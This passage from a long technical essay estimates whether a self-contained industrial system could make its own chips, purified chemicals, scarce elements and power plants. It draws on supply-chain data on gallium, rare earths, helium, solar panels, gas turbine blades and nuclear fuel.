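A mercury lamp is far easier to make than a tin-plasma source. Its light passes through air and glass, so the scanner doesn't need a large vacuum chamber or multilayer mirrors, but it still needs precise lenses and stages.

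Chips made with older processes can be closer in energy efficiency to newer ones than their age suggests. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that entered service in 2015, was made with a 28-nanometre process, which doesn't use EUV. It can perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second at up to 75 watts, or about 1.2 trillion per joule. The H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion a second at up to 700 watts, or about 2.8 trillion per joule. Counting arithmetic alone, the TPU needs only about 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

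Memory makes a bigger difference. Suppose a language model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and serves one user at a time. To produce each token, which is roughly a word, the hardware has to read all 70 gigabytes. The H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its stacked memory, so each token takes 0.02 seconds and about 15 joules. A first-generation TPU has 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory and reads 34 gigabytes a second. Nine of them could hold the model, but each token would take 0.23 seconds and about 150 joules, which is about 11 times as long and ten times as much energy as on the H100.

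Serving many users at once would reduce this penalty, because each time the chips read a weight, they could use it for several users. Faster memory would also reduce it, but then the system would have to make stacked memory. Nvidia's newer chips are more efficient than the H100, so the gap with current hardware is wider than in these figures. At the scale of the Stargate site in Abilene, a system with a tenfold penalty would use as much power as ten cities the size of Seattle, and a closed system would also have to build the power plants.

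### Writing patterns with electrons

An electron beam can draw features of a few nanometres without EUV light or a mask. Mask makers already use such beams to write the masks that scanners copy. The difficulty is speed, because the beam has to deliver a certain electric charge to every square centimetre of the pattern:

time = charge per unit area × area / beam current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. If an electron beam carrying 100 nanoamperes has to expose half of that area, and the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, one layer takes about 353,000 seconds, or four days. An EUV scanner prints a layer in about 16 seconds.

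A stronger beam would be faster but would tend to blur, because electrons repel one another. Thousands of weak beams in parallel could avoid the blur. The Dutch company Mapper tried this and aimed for about one wafer an hour with its first product, but went bankrupt in 2018.

A slow writer might be enough for a small factory that needs few chips. Patterning the 390 wafers in the lunar example would take nearly 90 single-beam writers a full year if each wafer had 20 layers. Coarser patterns would require considerably fewer writers, because a wider beam can carry more current without blurring too much. A factory that made only simple controllers might therefore need only a few writers, while one that made AI processors would need a great many.

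### Very small fabs

Another approach is to shrink the wafer and the machines. Japan's Minimal Fab system uses wafers 12.5 mm across and machines about 30 cm wide. Each wafer travels between machines in a sealed container, so the building doesn't need a cleanroom. A typical step is meant to take about a minute.

At one wafer a minute, such a line would process about 74 square centimetres of silicon an hour at each step. An EUV scanner processes roughly 2,100 times as much. Each wafer has an area of 123 square millimetres, too small to hold an H100 chip, which measures 814 square millimetres. The system would have to spread an AI processor over many small chips, and moving data between them takes time and energy.

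Small fabs also tend to print coarse features. Chips with features of about 1 micrometre, such as Intel's 486 processor of 1989, had around 7,000 transistors per square millimetre. At that density, one line would need more than two months to make as many transistors as one H100 contains, even without defects.

These transistors would also use much more energy. The energy needed to switch a transistor is roughly proportional to its capacitance (C) and the square of its voltage (V):

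E ∝ C × V²

If capacitance shrinks in line with feature size, a 1-micrometre chip running at 5 volts has about 36 times the capacitance and 31 times the squared voltage of a 28-nanometre chip at 0.9 volts. Each operation would take about 1,100 times as much energy as on Google's first TPU, and about 2,500 times as much as on an H100. These are rough estimates, because chips also differ in design and wiring.

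The machines in a small fab would still contain chips, and the fab would still need wafers, resists and pure gases. Small machines reduce a chip plant's mass and floor area much more than they reduce the number of different inputs it needs.

Chips from small fabs would be good enough for many machine controllers. By the same estimate, a neural network with a million weights that made 100 decisions a second would need only about a fifth of a watt for its arithmetic, and its weights would fit on eight one-megabit memory chips. The 70-billion-weight language model would need more than 530,000 of those chips. If each wafer held one chip, the line would take more than a year to make them.

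## Can it supply its own pure chemicals and rare materials?

Even a very small fab needs highly purified chemicals, and some of its materials come from only a few places. These are separate problems. Carbon dioxide is a common waste gas, but Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up CO₂ buying as supplies tighten* that by June 2026 South Korea's stocks of the high-purity grade that chipmakers use had fallen below their normal level. Better equipment can purify ordinary carbon dioxide to that grade, but it can't extract gallium from rock that contains none.

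### Parts per trillion

Chipmakers measure the impurities in their best chemicals in parts per trillion. One part per trillion is a gram in a million tons. Acid that is 99.99 per cent pure can contain 100 million parts per trillion of impurities.

A millilitre of liquid containing one part per trillion of iron has about 11 billion iron atoms in it. If it dried on a 300 mm wafer, it would leave about 15 million atoms on each square centimetre. At one part per billion, it would leave 15 billion, which is more than the roughly 10 billion that chipmakers have traditionally allowed. Copper is worse because it plates out of hydrofluoric acid onto bare silicon, so a wafer can collect it from the whole bath.

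Fabs use hydrofluoric acid to clean wafers and remove silicon dioxide. Making a kilogram of hydrogen fluoride takes about 2 kg of the mineral fluorspar and 2.5 kg of sulphuric acid, and leaves 3.4 kg of calcium sulphate as waste. Most of the other inputs are needed to purify, store and test the acid.

| Step | What happens | Further inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Sulphuric acid reacts with fluorspar in a hot kiln | Fluorspar, sulphuric acid, corrosion-resistant kiln |
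| Arsenic removal | An oxidizer turns arsenic into a compound that stays behind when the acid boils | Fluorine gas or another oxidizer |
| Distillation | The acid evaporates and leaves most metals behind | Plastic-lined columns, heat, cooling |
| Dilution | Very pure water absorbs the vapour | Membranes, ion-exchange resins, ultraviolet lamps |
| Filtering | A fine membrane catches particles | Fluorine-based plastic filters |
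| Filling | Machines fill clean drums in filtered air | High-purity plastic drums, valves, nitrogen |
| Testing | A mass spectrometer counts metal atoms | Argon, vacuum pumps, reference solutions, chips |

If each distillation removes 99 per cent of a metal, three distillations cut it from one part per million to one part per trillion. After that, contamination from the container limits the acid's purity. A fourth distillation makes no difference if the drum releases 50 parts per trillion of iron into the acid.

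The 1980 lunar factory would have used the same acid to dissolve soil. The appendix *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* suggests making the vessels from steel that forms a protective layer of iron fluoride. These vessels might work for soil, but they would add iron to acid meant for chips. The appendix also suggests a wax or plastic lining, which is closer to modern practice. Chemical companies use fluoropolymers, the family of plastics that includes non-stick pan coatings. Making fluoropolymers takes hydrogen fluoride, chloroform and usually an antimony catalyst.

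A factory needs hydrogen fluoride to make the plastic containers that hold hydrofluoric acid. This loop is fairly easy to start, because ordinary industrial hydrogen fluoride is good enough for making the plastic, and a long soak in pure acid cleans the finished containers.

Testing is harder to start. The mass spectrometer sprays a sample into argon plasma, then sorts the resulting ions by mass. Argon and oxygen can combine into an ion with almost the same mass as iron, so the instrument needs a way to remove it, such as a reaction with ammonia or hydrogen. Hydrofluoric acid would dissolve the instrument's usual quartz parts, so it needs parts made of plastic and sapphire or platinum. It also can't detect impurities below the level in the water and acid that technicians use to prepare samples, so a factory would have to improve its chemicals and its measurements together.

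Once a factory has a water plant and a mass spectrometer for one acid, it can use them for many other chemicals, so each new chemical should add fewer inputs than the last. Photoresists add more than most because they need special polymers, solvents and light-sensitive compounds. Companies also keep the recipes secret.

The NASA appendix predicted silicon purity of up to nine nines, or one part per billion of impurities, but said the team had not thoroughly investigated how to achieve it. Purification was a much larger gap than any missing element, since lunar soil is rich in silicon.

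### High-purity quartz

A crystal puller melts silicon in a crucible of fused quartz. The molten silicon slowly dissolves the crucible and picks up its impurities, and the crucible usually cracks when it cools, so wafer makers constantly need new ones. Quartz is made of silicon and oxygen, the two most common elements in the Earth's crust, but natural quartz with only about 20 parts per million of impurities is rare. The mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply an estimated 70 to 90 per cent of it.

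Hurricane Helene stopped the town's two producers, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, in late September 2024. Sibelco resumed production about two weeks later, and The Quartz Corp said it held safety stocks in several locations. Wafer production carried on, so nobody had to find a replacement. The interruption was too short to show what would happen if the mines closed for a year.

A system could avoid natural quartz by burning purified silicon tetrachloride vapour in a flame of hydrogen and oxygen, which produces synthetic quartz that is purer but more expensive. A factory that makes its own polysilicon already handles similar chemicals, so a lack of good natural quartz need not prevent closure.

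### Forty elements instead of 18

Scarcity becomes a much bigger problem once the factory makes modern electronics. The list below covers common materials in AI hardware and the chemicals and machines used to make it. Each row gives only elements not in the rows above.

| Use | Additional elements | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, memory and packaging | Hydrogen, boron, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, aluminium, silicon, phosphorus, titanium, cobalt, nickel, copper, germanium, arsenic, zirconium, silver, tin, hafnium, tantalum, tungsten | 20 |
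| Permanent magnets | Iron, gallium, praseodymium, neodymium, terbium, dysprosium | 26 |
| Power electronics | Manganese, zinc, barium | 29 |
| Gases, acids and parts of chipmaking machines | Helium, fluorine, neon, sulphur, chlorine, argon, bromine, krypton, molybdenum, yttrium, xenon | 40 |

Only 14 of these 40 are among NASA's 18. The other 26 include copper, tungsten, gallium and all the rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals. The lunar factory also needed sodium, magnesium, calcium and chromium, so a system that made everything on both lists would need 44 elements. That is a minimum, because neither list includes gold, palladium or ruthenium, which some chips or packages contain.

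Production of several of these elements is highly concentrated. The shares below are for 2025 and come mostly from the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026).

| Material | Where it occurs | Largest producers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Traces in bauxite and zinc ores | China 99% |
| Germanium | Traces in some zinc ores and lignite | China, nearly 60% of refining in 2023 |
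| Tungsten | Its own ores | China 79% |
| Rare earths | Mixed together in several minerals and clays | China 69% of mining |
| Helium | Natural gas | United States 43%, Qatar 33% |

The germanium share comes from *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. Tolcin (2026) notes in *Germanium* that production data are poor because most producers do not report their output. Even the United States, a large mining country, imports all of its gallium, tantalum, yttrium and fluorspar, along with 12 other minerals, according to *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*.

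### By-products need a larger industry

Schnebele (2026) reports in *Gallium* that bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains an average of 50 parts per million of gallium. Even with perfect recovery, a kilogram of gallium takes 20 tons of bauxite, which also yields 4 or 5 tons of aluminium. A system that needed 10 tons of gallium a year would have to process 200,000 tons of bauxite and use or discard more than 40,000 tons of aluminium.

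This also makes supply slow to respond to demand. At 2025 prices the kilogram of gallium was worth about $580 and the aluminium more than $10,000, so nobody would open a bauxite mine for the gallium. However, the more than 400 million tons of bauxite mined each year contain at least 20,000 tons of gallium, of which only about 900 tons are recovered. Existing refineries could raise output considerably by adding recovery equipment.

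Production of a by-product also stops when production of the main product does. A Tennessee zinc mine whose concentrates contained germanium suspended operations in November 2023, which ended that supply of germanium. Tungsten has its own mines, so producers can respond more directly to its price. *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026) reports that a new mine in Kazakhstan went from producing nothing to 2,400 tons in 2025, though China still mined 67,000 of the world's 85,000 tons.

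Rare earths come mixed together in ore, so producing the ones for magnets also produces the others. At Mountain Pass in California, cerium and lanthanum make up about 80 per cent of the rare earths in the ore, while the magnet metals neodymium and praseodymium make up about 16 per cent. Each kilogram of magnet metal therefore comes with about 5 kg of cerium and lanthanum, which are worth much less.

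Separating them is difficult because they react in almost the same way. A plant dissolves the ore concentrate in acid and mixes it with an organic liquid that absorbs one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. If each stage multiplies the ratio between two elements by 1.5, going from equal amounts to 999 parts in 1,000 takes:

ln(999) / ln(1.5) ≈ 17 stages

Purifying the other element to the same level takes another 17. Real plants use many more, because they separate a whole series of elements and never achieve ideal conditions. They also have to handle radioactive thorium and uranium in many ores.

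China's share of the supply chain for magnet rare earths rises at each step. In 2024 it had 60 per cent of mining, 91 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of magnet production, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. US mines produced 51,000 tons of rare earths in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*, but the country produced only 8,900 tons of rare-earth compounds and metals, according to the research institute CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. *China strikes at West's softest rare earths spot* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a new refinery takes about five years to build and ramp up. Some of the equipment, such as the steel cells in which the liquids mix, has very few suppliers outside China.

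A closed system would have to dig the ore and make those cells, the acid and the organic liquid. It would also need a large territory, because good deposits of all 44 elements rarely lie close together. Alternatively, it could process ordinary rock, with the very high extraction ratios that NASA calculated for its longer lists.

### What happened when supplies stopped

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shut down two Ukrainian companies that supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon. The lasers in older lithography scanners run on a gas that is mostly neon. Chipmakers used their stocks and paid much higher prices, but no major fab closed for lack of neon. Chinese producers increased their output, and SK Hynix was soon getting about 40 per cent of its neon from South Korea.

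Neon supplies were relatively easy to replace because neon comes from air, which is the same everywhere. But air contains only about 18 parts per million of it, so a litre of neon takes some 55,000 litres of air. Producers usually collect neon at plants that already separate air to make oxygen for steelworks.

China has restricted gallium exports for longer. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024. It suspended the ban a year later and has extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), in People's Daily. But China's exports of raw gallium, which fell 94 per cent in 2025, had still not recovered by spring 2026, when the price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram, as Hart and Funaiole report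 in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*.

US users had 3,400 kg of gallium in stock at the end of 2025, enough for about 65 days at their usage rate of 19,000 kg a year. They did not run out, because US imports of gallium metal more than doubled that year. Most of these imports came from countries that recycle waste from semiconductor factories, and Hart and Funaiole point out that the waste originally came from Chinese gallium. Recycling has therefore kept production going without replacing the original source. Hart and Funaiole do not expect new plants outside China to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

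A larger stock would have been easy to store. Ten years of US gallium use is 190 tons, which takes up about 32 cubic metres and would have cost about $110 million at the average 2025 import price. But 190 tons is a fifth of the world's annual output, so buying it quickly would have pushed up the price.

Germanium followed a similar pattern. China exported 36,656 kg of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023 and 7,520 kg in the same months of 2025. US imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, while imports of germanium dioxide rose by about half. US companies also recycled scrap from lenses, optical fibres and solar cells.

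Shortages of rare earths reached factories much faster. After China introduced controls in April 2025, its magnet exports in May fell to 1,239 tons, 74 per cent less than a year earlier, according to S&P Global. Within weeks, carmakers reported supply problems, and some cut production or temporarily closed plants. China's exports recovered to 5,952 tons by December because it granted licences; other producers had not taken over. Wider controls that China announced in October 2025 are on hold until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

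Yttrium took longer to recover. CSIS says that China shipped only 17 tons to the United States in the eight months after the controls began, down from 333 tons in the eight months before, and aerospace companies rationed it. In May 2025, the Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium oxide in Malaysia, becoming the first company outside China to do so in commercial quantities. The International Energy Agency estimates that a one-year stockpile of the magnet rare earths and magnets that other countries import would have a net operating cost of only about $200 million. But it would cover only one of the five years it takes to bring a new refinery into full operation.

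### The helium shortage of 2026

Chipmakers blow helium over the backs of wafers to keep them cool during etching. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply until 2 March 2026, when Iranian drone attacks shut down the natural gas plant that also produced its helium. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also trapped about 200 special helium containers, each worth about $1 million. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* that the containers keep helium liquid for only 35 to 48 days before it starts to warm up and escape.

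Estimates of chipmakers' stocks varied widely. A consultant quoted by Tom's Hardware thought they could store about six weeks' supply. TrendForce reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had enough for more than two months, and Firstpost reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had enough for four to six months. According to The Stack, some chipmakers were considering which production lines to stop if they ran short, perhaps as early as the end of April.

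Eight months after the cut-off, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plants closing. One of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, was rationing helium to its customers. None of the reported stocks would have lasted eight months, so new supplies must have replaced much of the lost helium.

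Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July 2026, the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Russia introduced helium export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China temporarily banned helium exports in July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

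Helium suppliers put chipmakers and hospitals first in a shortage. In the United States, semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres account for only 17 per cent of helium use, the same share as balloons and other lifting gas (Goodin 2026, *Helium and Rare Gases*). The chip industry could therefore survive a large shortage by taking helium from other users. A closed system with no non-essential uses would have to cut essential ones, unless it had enough helium in underground storage.

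### How long recycling can make a stock last

If a system recovers a fraction r of a material each time it recycles it, the share left after n cycles is rⁿ. With 95 per cent recovery, about half is left after 14 cycles:

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

If equipment lasts five years and 95 per cent of a material is recovered each cycle, half of the material is gone after about 14 cycles, or 70 years. At 80 per cent recovery, half is gone after about three cycles, or 15 years. These percentages have to include every loss, from collection to final purification. Three steps that each recover 98 per cent together recover only 94 per cent.

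Current recycling rates are much lower for many materials. Schnebele reports that US companies recycle gallium only from factory waste, not from discarded products. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, reports that they recover small quantities of heavy rare earths, such as terbium and dysprosium, from old magnets. Large US users of helium seldom recycle it, though closed-loop systems are becoming more common. A self-contained system could recycle more because it would have records of where all its old equipment was and what materials it contained.

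Some materials would still be very hard to recover. A 2-nanometre film of hafnium oxide covering an entire 300 mm wafer would make hafnium about 9 parts per million of the wafer's mass, only two or three times its average concentration in the Earth's crust. The fab etches most of that film away, so the finished wafer contains even less.

Recycling also helps a growing system much less than one of constant size, so a growing system has to keep mining. If output doubles every year and equipment lasts ten years, this year's scrap comes from equipment made when output was 1,024 times smaller. Even at 95 per cent recovery, that scrap supplies less than 0.1 per cent of what the system needs. If output grows by 30 per cent a year instead, it supplies about 7 per cent.

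### Using something else

Substitution can reduce a system's need for a scarce material, but it often requires using another. Molybdenum can replace tungsten in some products, and indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some lasers. Antimony can replace germanium in certain catalysts, but China's suspended ban covers both elements. Saloum notes that most alternatives to tungsten carbide tools reduce tungsten use rather than eliminate it.

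After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and industry worked to reduce the country's demand, which the International Energy Agency puts at 30 per cent below its 2010 level. At that lower rate of use, a stock lasts about 43 per cent longer, but Japan still needs 70 per cent of the amount it used in 2010.

Helium has no good substitute for cooling wafers in current processes. The physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that neon could work but might cost 10,000 times as much. Because neon comes from air, a closed system without helium-rich natural gas might still use it, if it could build large enough air-separation plants and recycle nearly all of the neon.

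The most effective substitution may be to make an older kind of chip. Chips from around 1980 had aluminium wiring and silicon dioxide insulation, so they did not need copper wiring, tantalum barriers or hafnium oxide. They also tolerated more contamination, so the chemicals used to make them would need less purification. But they use so much more energy per operation that a system relying on them would need far more power plants to do the same computing.

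## Can it build and fuel its own power plants?

A factory could have enough energy to build more power plants but be unable to make their parts. A large gas turbine weighs about 400 tons and can generate 500 megawatts. If making it took 100 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, several times as much as smelting aluminium, the turbine would generate the electricity used to make it in a little over three days. But that electricity wouldn't help a factory build a second turbine if it couldn't cast the blades.

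### Energy payback and growth

Energy payback time is how long a power plant takes to generate as much energy as it took to make. It looked like a serious obstacle for solar power when Lindmayer (1977), of the American solar company Solarex, calculated 6.4 years for a typical panel and 3.8 years under more favourable conditions. Frischknecht (2022), in *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems*, gives 1.2 years for a European rooftop system with single-crystal silicon panels, including the cables, mountings and inverter. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, give about one year, depending on location.

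A short payback time lets a power system grow quickly by investing its own output. Suppose that the system generates P units of energy a year and spends a share f of them on building new plants. If the payback time is τ years, each extra unit of yearly output costs τ units to build, so the investment adds fP/τ to yearly output. If plants last L years, the system also loses about P/L as old ones close. Dividing the difference by P gives the growth rate:

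growth rate = f/τ − 1/L

With a payback time (τ) of 1 year, a lifetime (L) of 30 years and half of all output reinvested, the growth rate is 0.5 − 0.033, or about 0.47 a year. The doubling time is ln(2)/0.47, or about 1.5 years. Replacing old plants takes τ/L of the output, or about 3 per cent.

Panel lifetime has little effect on doubling time at this speed. Stucki (2026), in *IEA-PVPS Task 12 Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems*, assumes that panels last 30 years, while Philipps and Warmuth assume about 20, but the doubling time is close to 1.5 years either way. Payback time matters much more. With Lindmayer's payback time of 6.4 years, doubling would take about 15 years.

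The world's solar industry grows more slowly than the formula allows. According to ITRPV (2026), an industry roadmap, installed capacity rose from 2,176 to 2,844 gigawatts in 2025, a rate that would double it in about 2.6 years. Manufacturers shipped 706 gigawatts of panels that year. If the payback time was one year, making those panels took about 28 per cent as much energy as all the world's panels generated. The industry's factories could have made about twice as many panels, so energy didn't limit its growth.

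The formula also leaves out several things that would slow a self-contained system down. For example, it assumes new plants start working as soon as the system spends the energy to build them. A one-year delay would raise the doubling time in the example from 1.5 years to about 2.1, and a five-year delay would raise it to about 4.

Another problem is that Frischknecht measures payback in primary energy, which credits each unit of solar electricity with the larger amount of fuel that ordinary power stations would have used to produce it. Suppose that these stations use 2.5 kilowatt-hours of fuel per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and that making a panel takes 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 500 of heat from fuel. Making the panel then takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours of primary energy. If the panel generates 400 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, it gets credit for 1,000 and pays back in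 one year. In a system without fuel, electricity would have to provide the heat too, so making the panel would take 700 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Payback would take 1.75 years, and the doubling time would be about 2.7 years.

Building new factories also takes energy. In Stucki's data, each square metre of solar cells accounts for about six billionths of a cell factory. That is reasonable for an industry whose factories already exist and will run for many years, but a system starting from nothing has to build a whole factory before it gets its first cell.

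### Making solar panels

Solar panels need no fuel and have no moving parts, but most of them, like chips, are made from polysilicon. ITRPV describes it as the most expensive material in a silicon solar cell. In 2025 about 85 per cent of it came from reactors that grow it on hot rods, like those used for chips, and the rest from reactors that grow it as small grains. Solar cells tolerate more impurities than chips do, but a gigawatt of panels takes about 2,000 tons of polysilicon.

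As with chips, the polysilicon is made into single crystals and then sawn into wafers. The saws use diamond-coated wire, and each cut turns a layer of silicon 49 micrometres thick into dust. If the wafers are 130 micrometres thick, that is more than a quarter of the sliced crystal. The system therefore has to make diamond-coated wire and either recycle the dust or purify extra silicon.

Stucki's inventory, which draws on data from 83 factories, lists what is needed to turn those wafers into cells. The table gives the main inputs for TOPCon cells, a common type. The right-hand column assumes that a gigawatt needs 4 million square metres of cells.

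| Input | Per square metre | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 121 kg | 484,000 tons |
| Nitrogen | 711 g | 2,800 tons |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 373 g | 1,500 tons |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 243 g | 970 tons |
| Sodium hydroxide | 95 g | 380 tons |
| Hydrochloric acid | 31 g | 120 tons |
| Silane | 5 g | 20 tons |
| Metal pastes for the contacts | 3 g | 12 tons |
| Electricity | 16.6 kWh | 66 GWh |

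A solar panel in central Europe would generate the electricity for this step in less than a month. Most of the energy used to make a panel goes into other stages, such as purifying the silicon and making the glass and aluminium frame.

The few grams of metal paste are the hardest to supply from ordinary rock, because they are mostly silver, which makes up less than 0.1 parts per million of the Earth's crust. According to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), the panels shipped in 2025 used about 7,244 tons of silver, or 21.4 per cent of world supply, though another survey's estimate is 17 per cent.

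Copper is in principle a good substitute for silver. Manufacturers have begun to use it in heterojunction cells, another silicon type, and the roadmap forecasts that silver-only contacts will fall to 8 per cent of that type's market by 2036. TOPCon cells are expected to keep using silver, but to need about 6.3 milligrams per watt instead of 10. Cadmium telluride thin-film panels use neither polysilicon nor silver paste, and Frischknecht puts their energy payback time at only 0.9 years. But tellurium is a scarce by-product of copper refining, so the panels with the shortest payback time are not the easiest for a closed system to make.

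### Inverters and batteries

Panels produce direct current, so a system needs inverters to supply equipment that runs on alternating current. Inverters contain power transistors and control chips. Stucki assumes that they last 15 years, half as long as panels, so each panel needs a second inverter during its life. A system could use some direct current without inverters, for example to smelt aluminium, but it would still need power electronics to adjust the voltage.

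Running on solar power day and night also requires batteries. Suppose a data centre needs a steady gigawatt at a sunny site where panels average a quarter of their rated output. It would need 4 gigawatts of panels, plus 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to cover 16 hours without useful sun. A cloudy week would require much more storage or another source of power.

If making each kilowatt-hour of battery took 150 kilowatt-hours of electricity, the batteries would add about three months to the payback time. Lithium iron phosphate batteries would need about 1,600 tons of lithium. Sodium batteries would need none but store less energy per kilogram. A factory could do without batteries by running only in daylight, but its machines would be idle most of the time, and crystal pullers can't stop halfway through a crystal every evening.

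Solar equipment is easy to buy but comes mostly from one country. IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025) reports that China made 86 per cent of the world's panels in 2024. The Chinese companies Huawei and Sungrow supplied 55 per cent of inverters that year, according to PV Tech's *APAC led 589GW global PV inverters shipments in 2024* (2025). The ten largest makers of grid battery cells are all Chinese and shipped 83.3 per cent of the total in the first half of 2026, according to Benchmark's *Who shipped the most BESS cells and systems in H1 2026?* (2026). These figures don't show whether new factories could be built elsewhere.

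### Solar breeders

A solar breeder is a factory that makes solar panels using power from its own panels. Solarex built the best-known attempt in Frederick, Maryland, in 1981. Its roof held what was then the world's largest solar array, according to Clean Energy Authority's *BP Solar to close iconic solar-powered building, refocus solar efforts*. Energy Central's *Solar Re-onshoring* gives the array's peak power as 200 kilowatts.

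The 200-kilowatt array was far too small to sustain a large factory. Each year, an array can power the production of new panels equal to its own capacity divided by the energy payback time in years. At Lindmayer's figure of 6.4 years, 200 kilowatts could support only about 31 kilowatts of new panels a year. Even with a one-year payback time, it could support only 200 kilowatts a year. These figures count the energy used in every stage of production, but the factory did only some of them. It cast silicon blocks, sliced them and made cells, but relied on other industries for materials such as glass and metals.

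The oil company BP, which later owned the factory, found production overseas cheaper. It ended casting, wafer slicing and cell making at the factory in March 2010, cutting about 320 of 430 jobs, according to Solar Industry's *BP Solar shutting down remaining operations in Maryland*. CBS News' *Wrecking Ball Swings At Frederick Solar Plant* (2013) reports that a new owner then demolished the building to make way for a business park.

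Japanese and Algerian researchers later proposed a Sahara Solar Breeder, which would make silicon for solar panels from desert sand and use the panels' power to make more panels. They studied how to purify the sand, but nobody has built the factory.

A modern solar breeder would need panels across a field instead of on a roof. Powering the production of a gigawatt of panels a year, at an energy payback time of one year, takes a gigawatt of panels with a combined area of about 4 square kilometres. The cell-making step alone would need less than a tenth of that. A solar factory powered this way could achieve energy closure, but it would still lack material closure if it bought its polysilicon, glass and silver.

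### NASA's solar canopy

The 1980 lunar factory was supposed to make the solar panels that powered it. A roof of solar cells would cover the whole factory, 3 or 4 metres above the ground. Freitas and Zachary estimate that the seed would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts, and take 1.7 megawatts as the nominal figure. After growing a thousandfold, the factory could generate about 2 gigawatts.

The upper estimate is more than the canopy could supply. With the sun directly overhead, a disc 120 metres across receives about 15.4 megawatts of sunlight, so the cells would have to convert 75 per cent of it into electricity. Today's TOPCon panels convert 23.5 per cent. To reach the nominal figure, an average of 1.7 megawatts over the lunar day, flat cells would have to convert only about 17 per cent of the sunlight.

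If the factory did need 11.5 megawatts, it would require about five times as much canopy, even with cells as good as today's. At the planned 22 tons per disc, the canopy would weigh about 110 tons, more than the entire seed. The planned canopy is also very light, at about 2 kg per square metre including supports, while a modern panel with glass on both sides weighs around six times as much. Thin panels are more practical on the Moon, where there is no wind or hail, but the design depends on somebody making them.

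The lunar factory couldn't make solar cells the way factories on Earth do. By Stucki's figures, the cells for one canopy would take about 2.7 tons of hydrogen fluoride and 1,400 tons of water, but the factory's budget allowed 190 kg of hydrogen fluoride and 700 kg of water. It would have to reuse both many times or make the cells with almost no liquids. It would also have to do without silver and copper, which were not among its 18 elements.

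### Gas turbines

Gas turbines quickly generate as much energy as was used to make them, but their first rows of blades are very difficult to make. The gas reaching these blades can be hotter than 1,500°C, above the melting point of their nickel alloy. Cool air flowing through narrow channels in each blade keeps the metal solid, and a ceramic coating, usually containing yttrium, slows the flow of heat into it.

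Foundries cast many of the blades as single crystals, because metal in hot, spinning blades tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between crystals. A worker or machine forms wax around a ceramic core shaped like the cooling channels, coats the wax with more ceramic, then melts the wax out. A vacuum furnace fills the mould with metal and slowly lowers the mould out of the heat. Crystals start growing at the bottom, but a narrow spiral passage lets only one through to fill the blade. Chemicals then dissolve the core. A small flaw at any stage can ruin the casting.

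Some of these alloys contain about 3 per cent rhenium, which makes up less than one part per billion of ordinary rock. A 1 kg blade would need about 30 grams, which is all the rhenium in at least 30,000 tons of such rock. Rhenium instead comes mainly from copper mines, where it is a by-product of a by-product.

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. A few specialist foundries, led by Howmet and Precision Castparts, supply many of the blades. In December 2025, GE Vernova expected to end the year with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, or about four years of output at the 20 gigawatts or so a year it planned to produce from mid-2026.

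A system could avoid single-crystal blades by accepting lower efficiency. The first gas turbine to supply a public grid, at Neuchâtel in Switzerland in 1939, ran at about 550°C and turned 17 per cent of its fuel energy into electricity. The best modern plants, which also use the turbine's exhaust to make steam, exceed 60 per cent. A better compromise would be to burn the gas under a boiler and use only a steam turbine. This can reach about 40 per cent with steel blades, but it burns about 50 per cent more fuel than a modern plant for the same amount of electricity.

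The system would need wells, compressors and pipelines for any type of gas turbine. A one-gigawatt plant running at 60 per cent efficiency burns roughly 4 million cubic metres of gas a day, far too much to store in ordinary tanks on site. Without underground storage, the system's run-down time after a pipeline failure would probably be hours or days. Gas fields also run out, so a growing system would have to keep finding new ones.

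### Nuclear plants

Nuclear fuel is much easier to store. A one-gigawatt reactor of the common type uses about 22 tons of enriched uranium a year, so ten years' supply is only 220 tons. But the fuel is difficult to make, because natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits most readily, and these reactors usually need 3 to 5 per cent.

Enrichment plants turn the uranium into a gas and pass it through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. To make 1 kg of fuel at 4.5 per cent, a plant that leaves 0.25 per cent in its waste needs:

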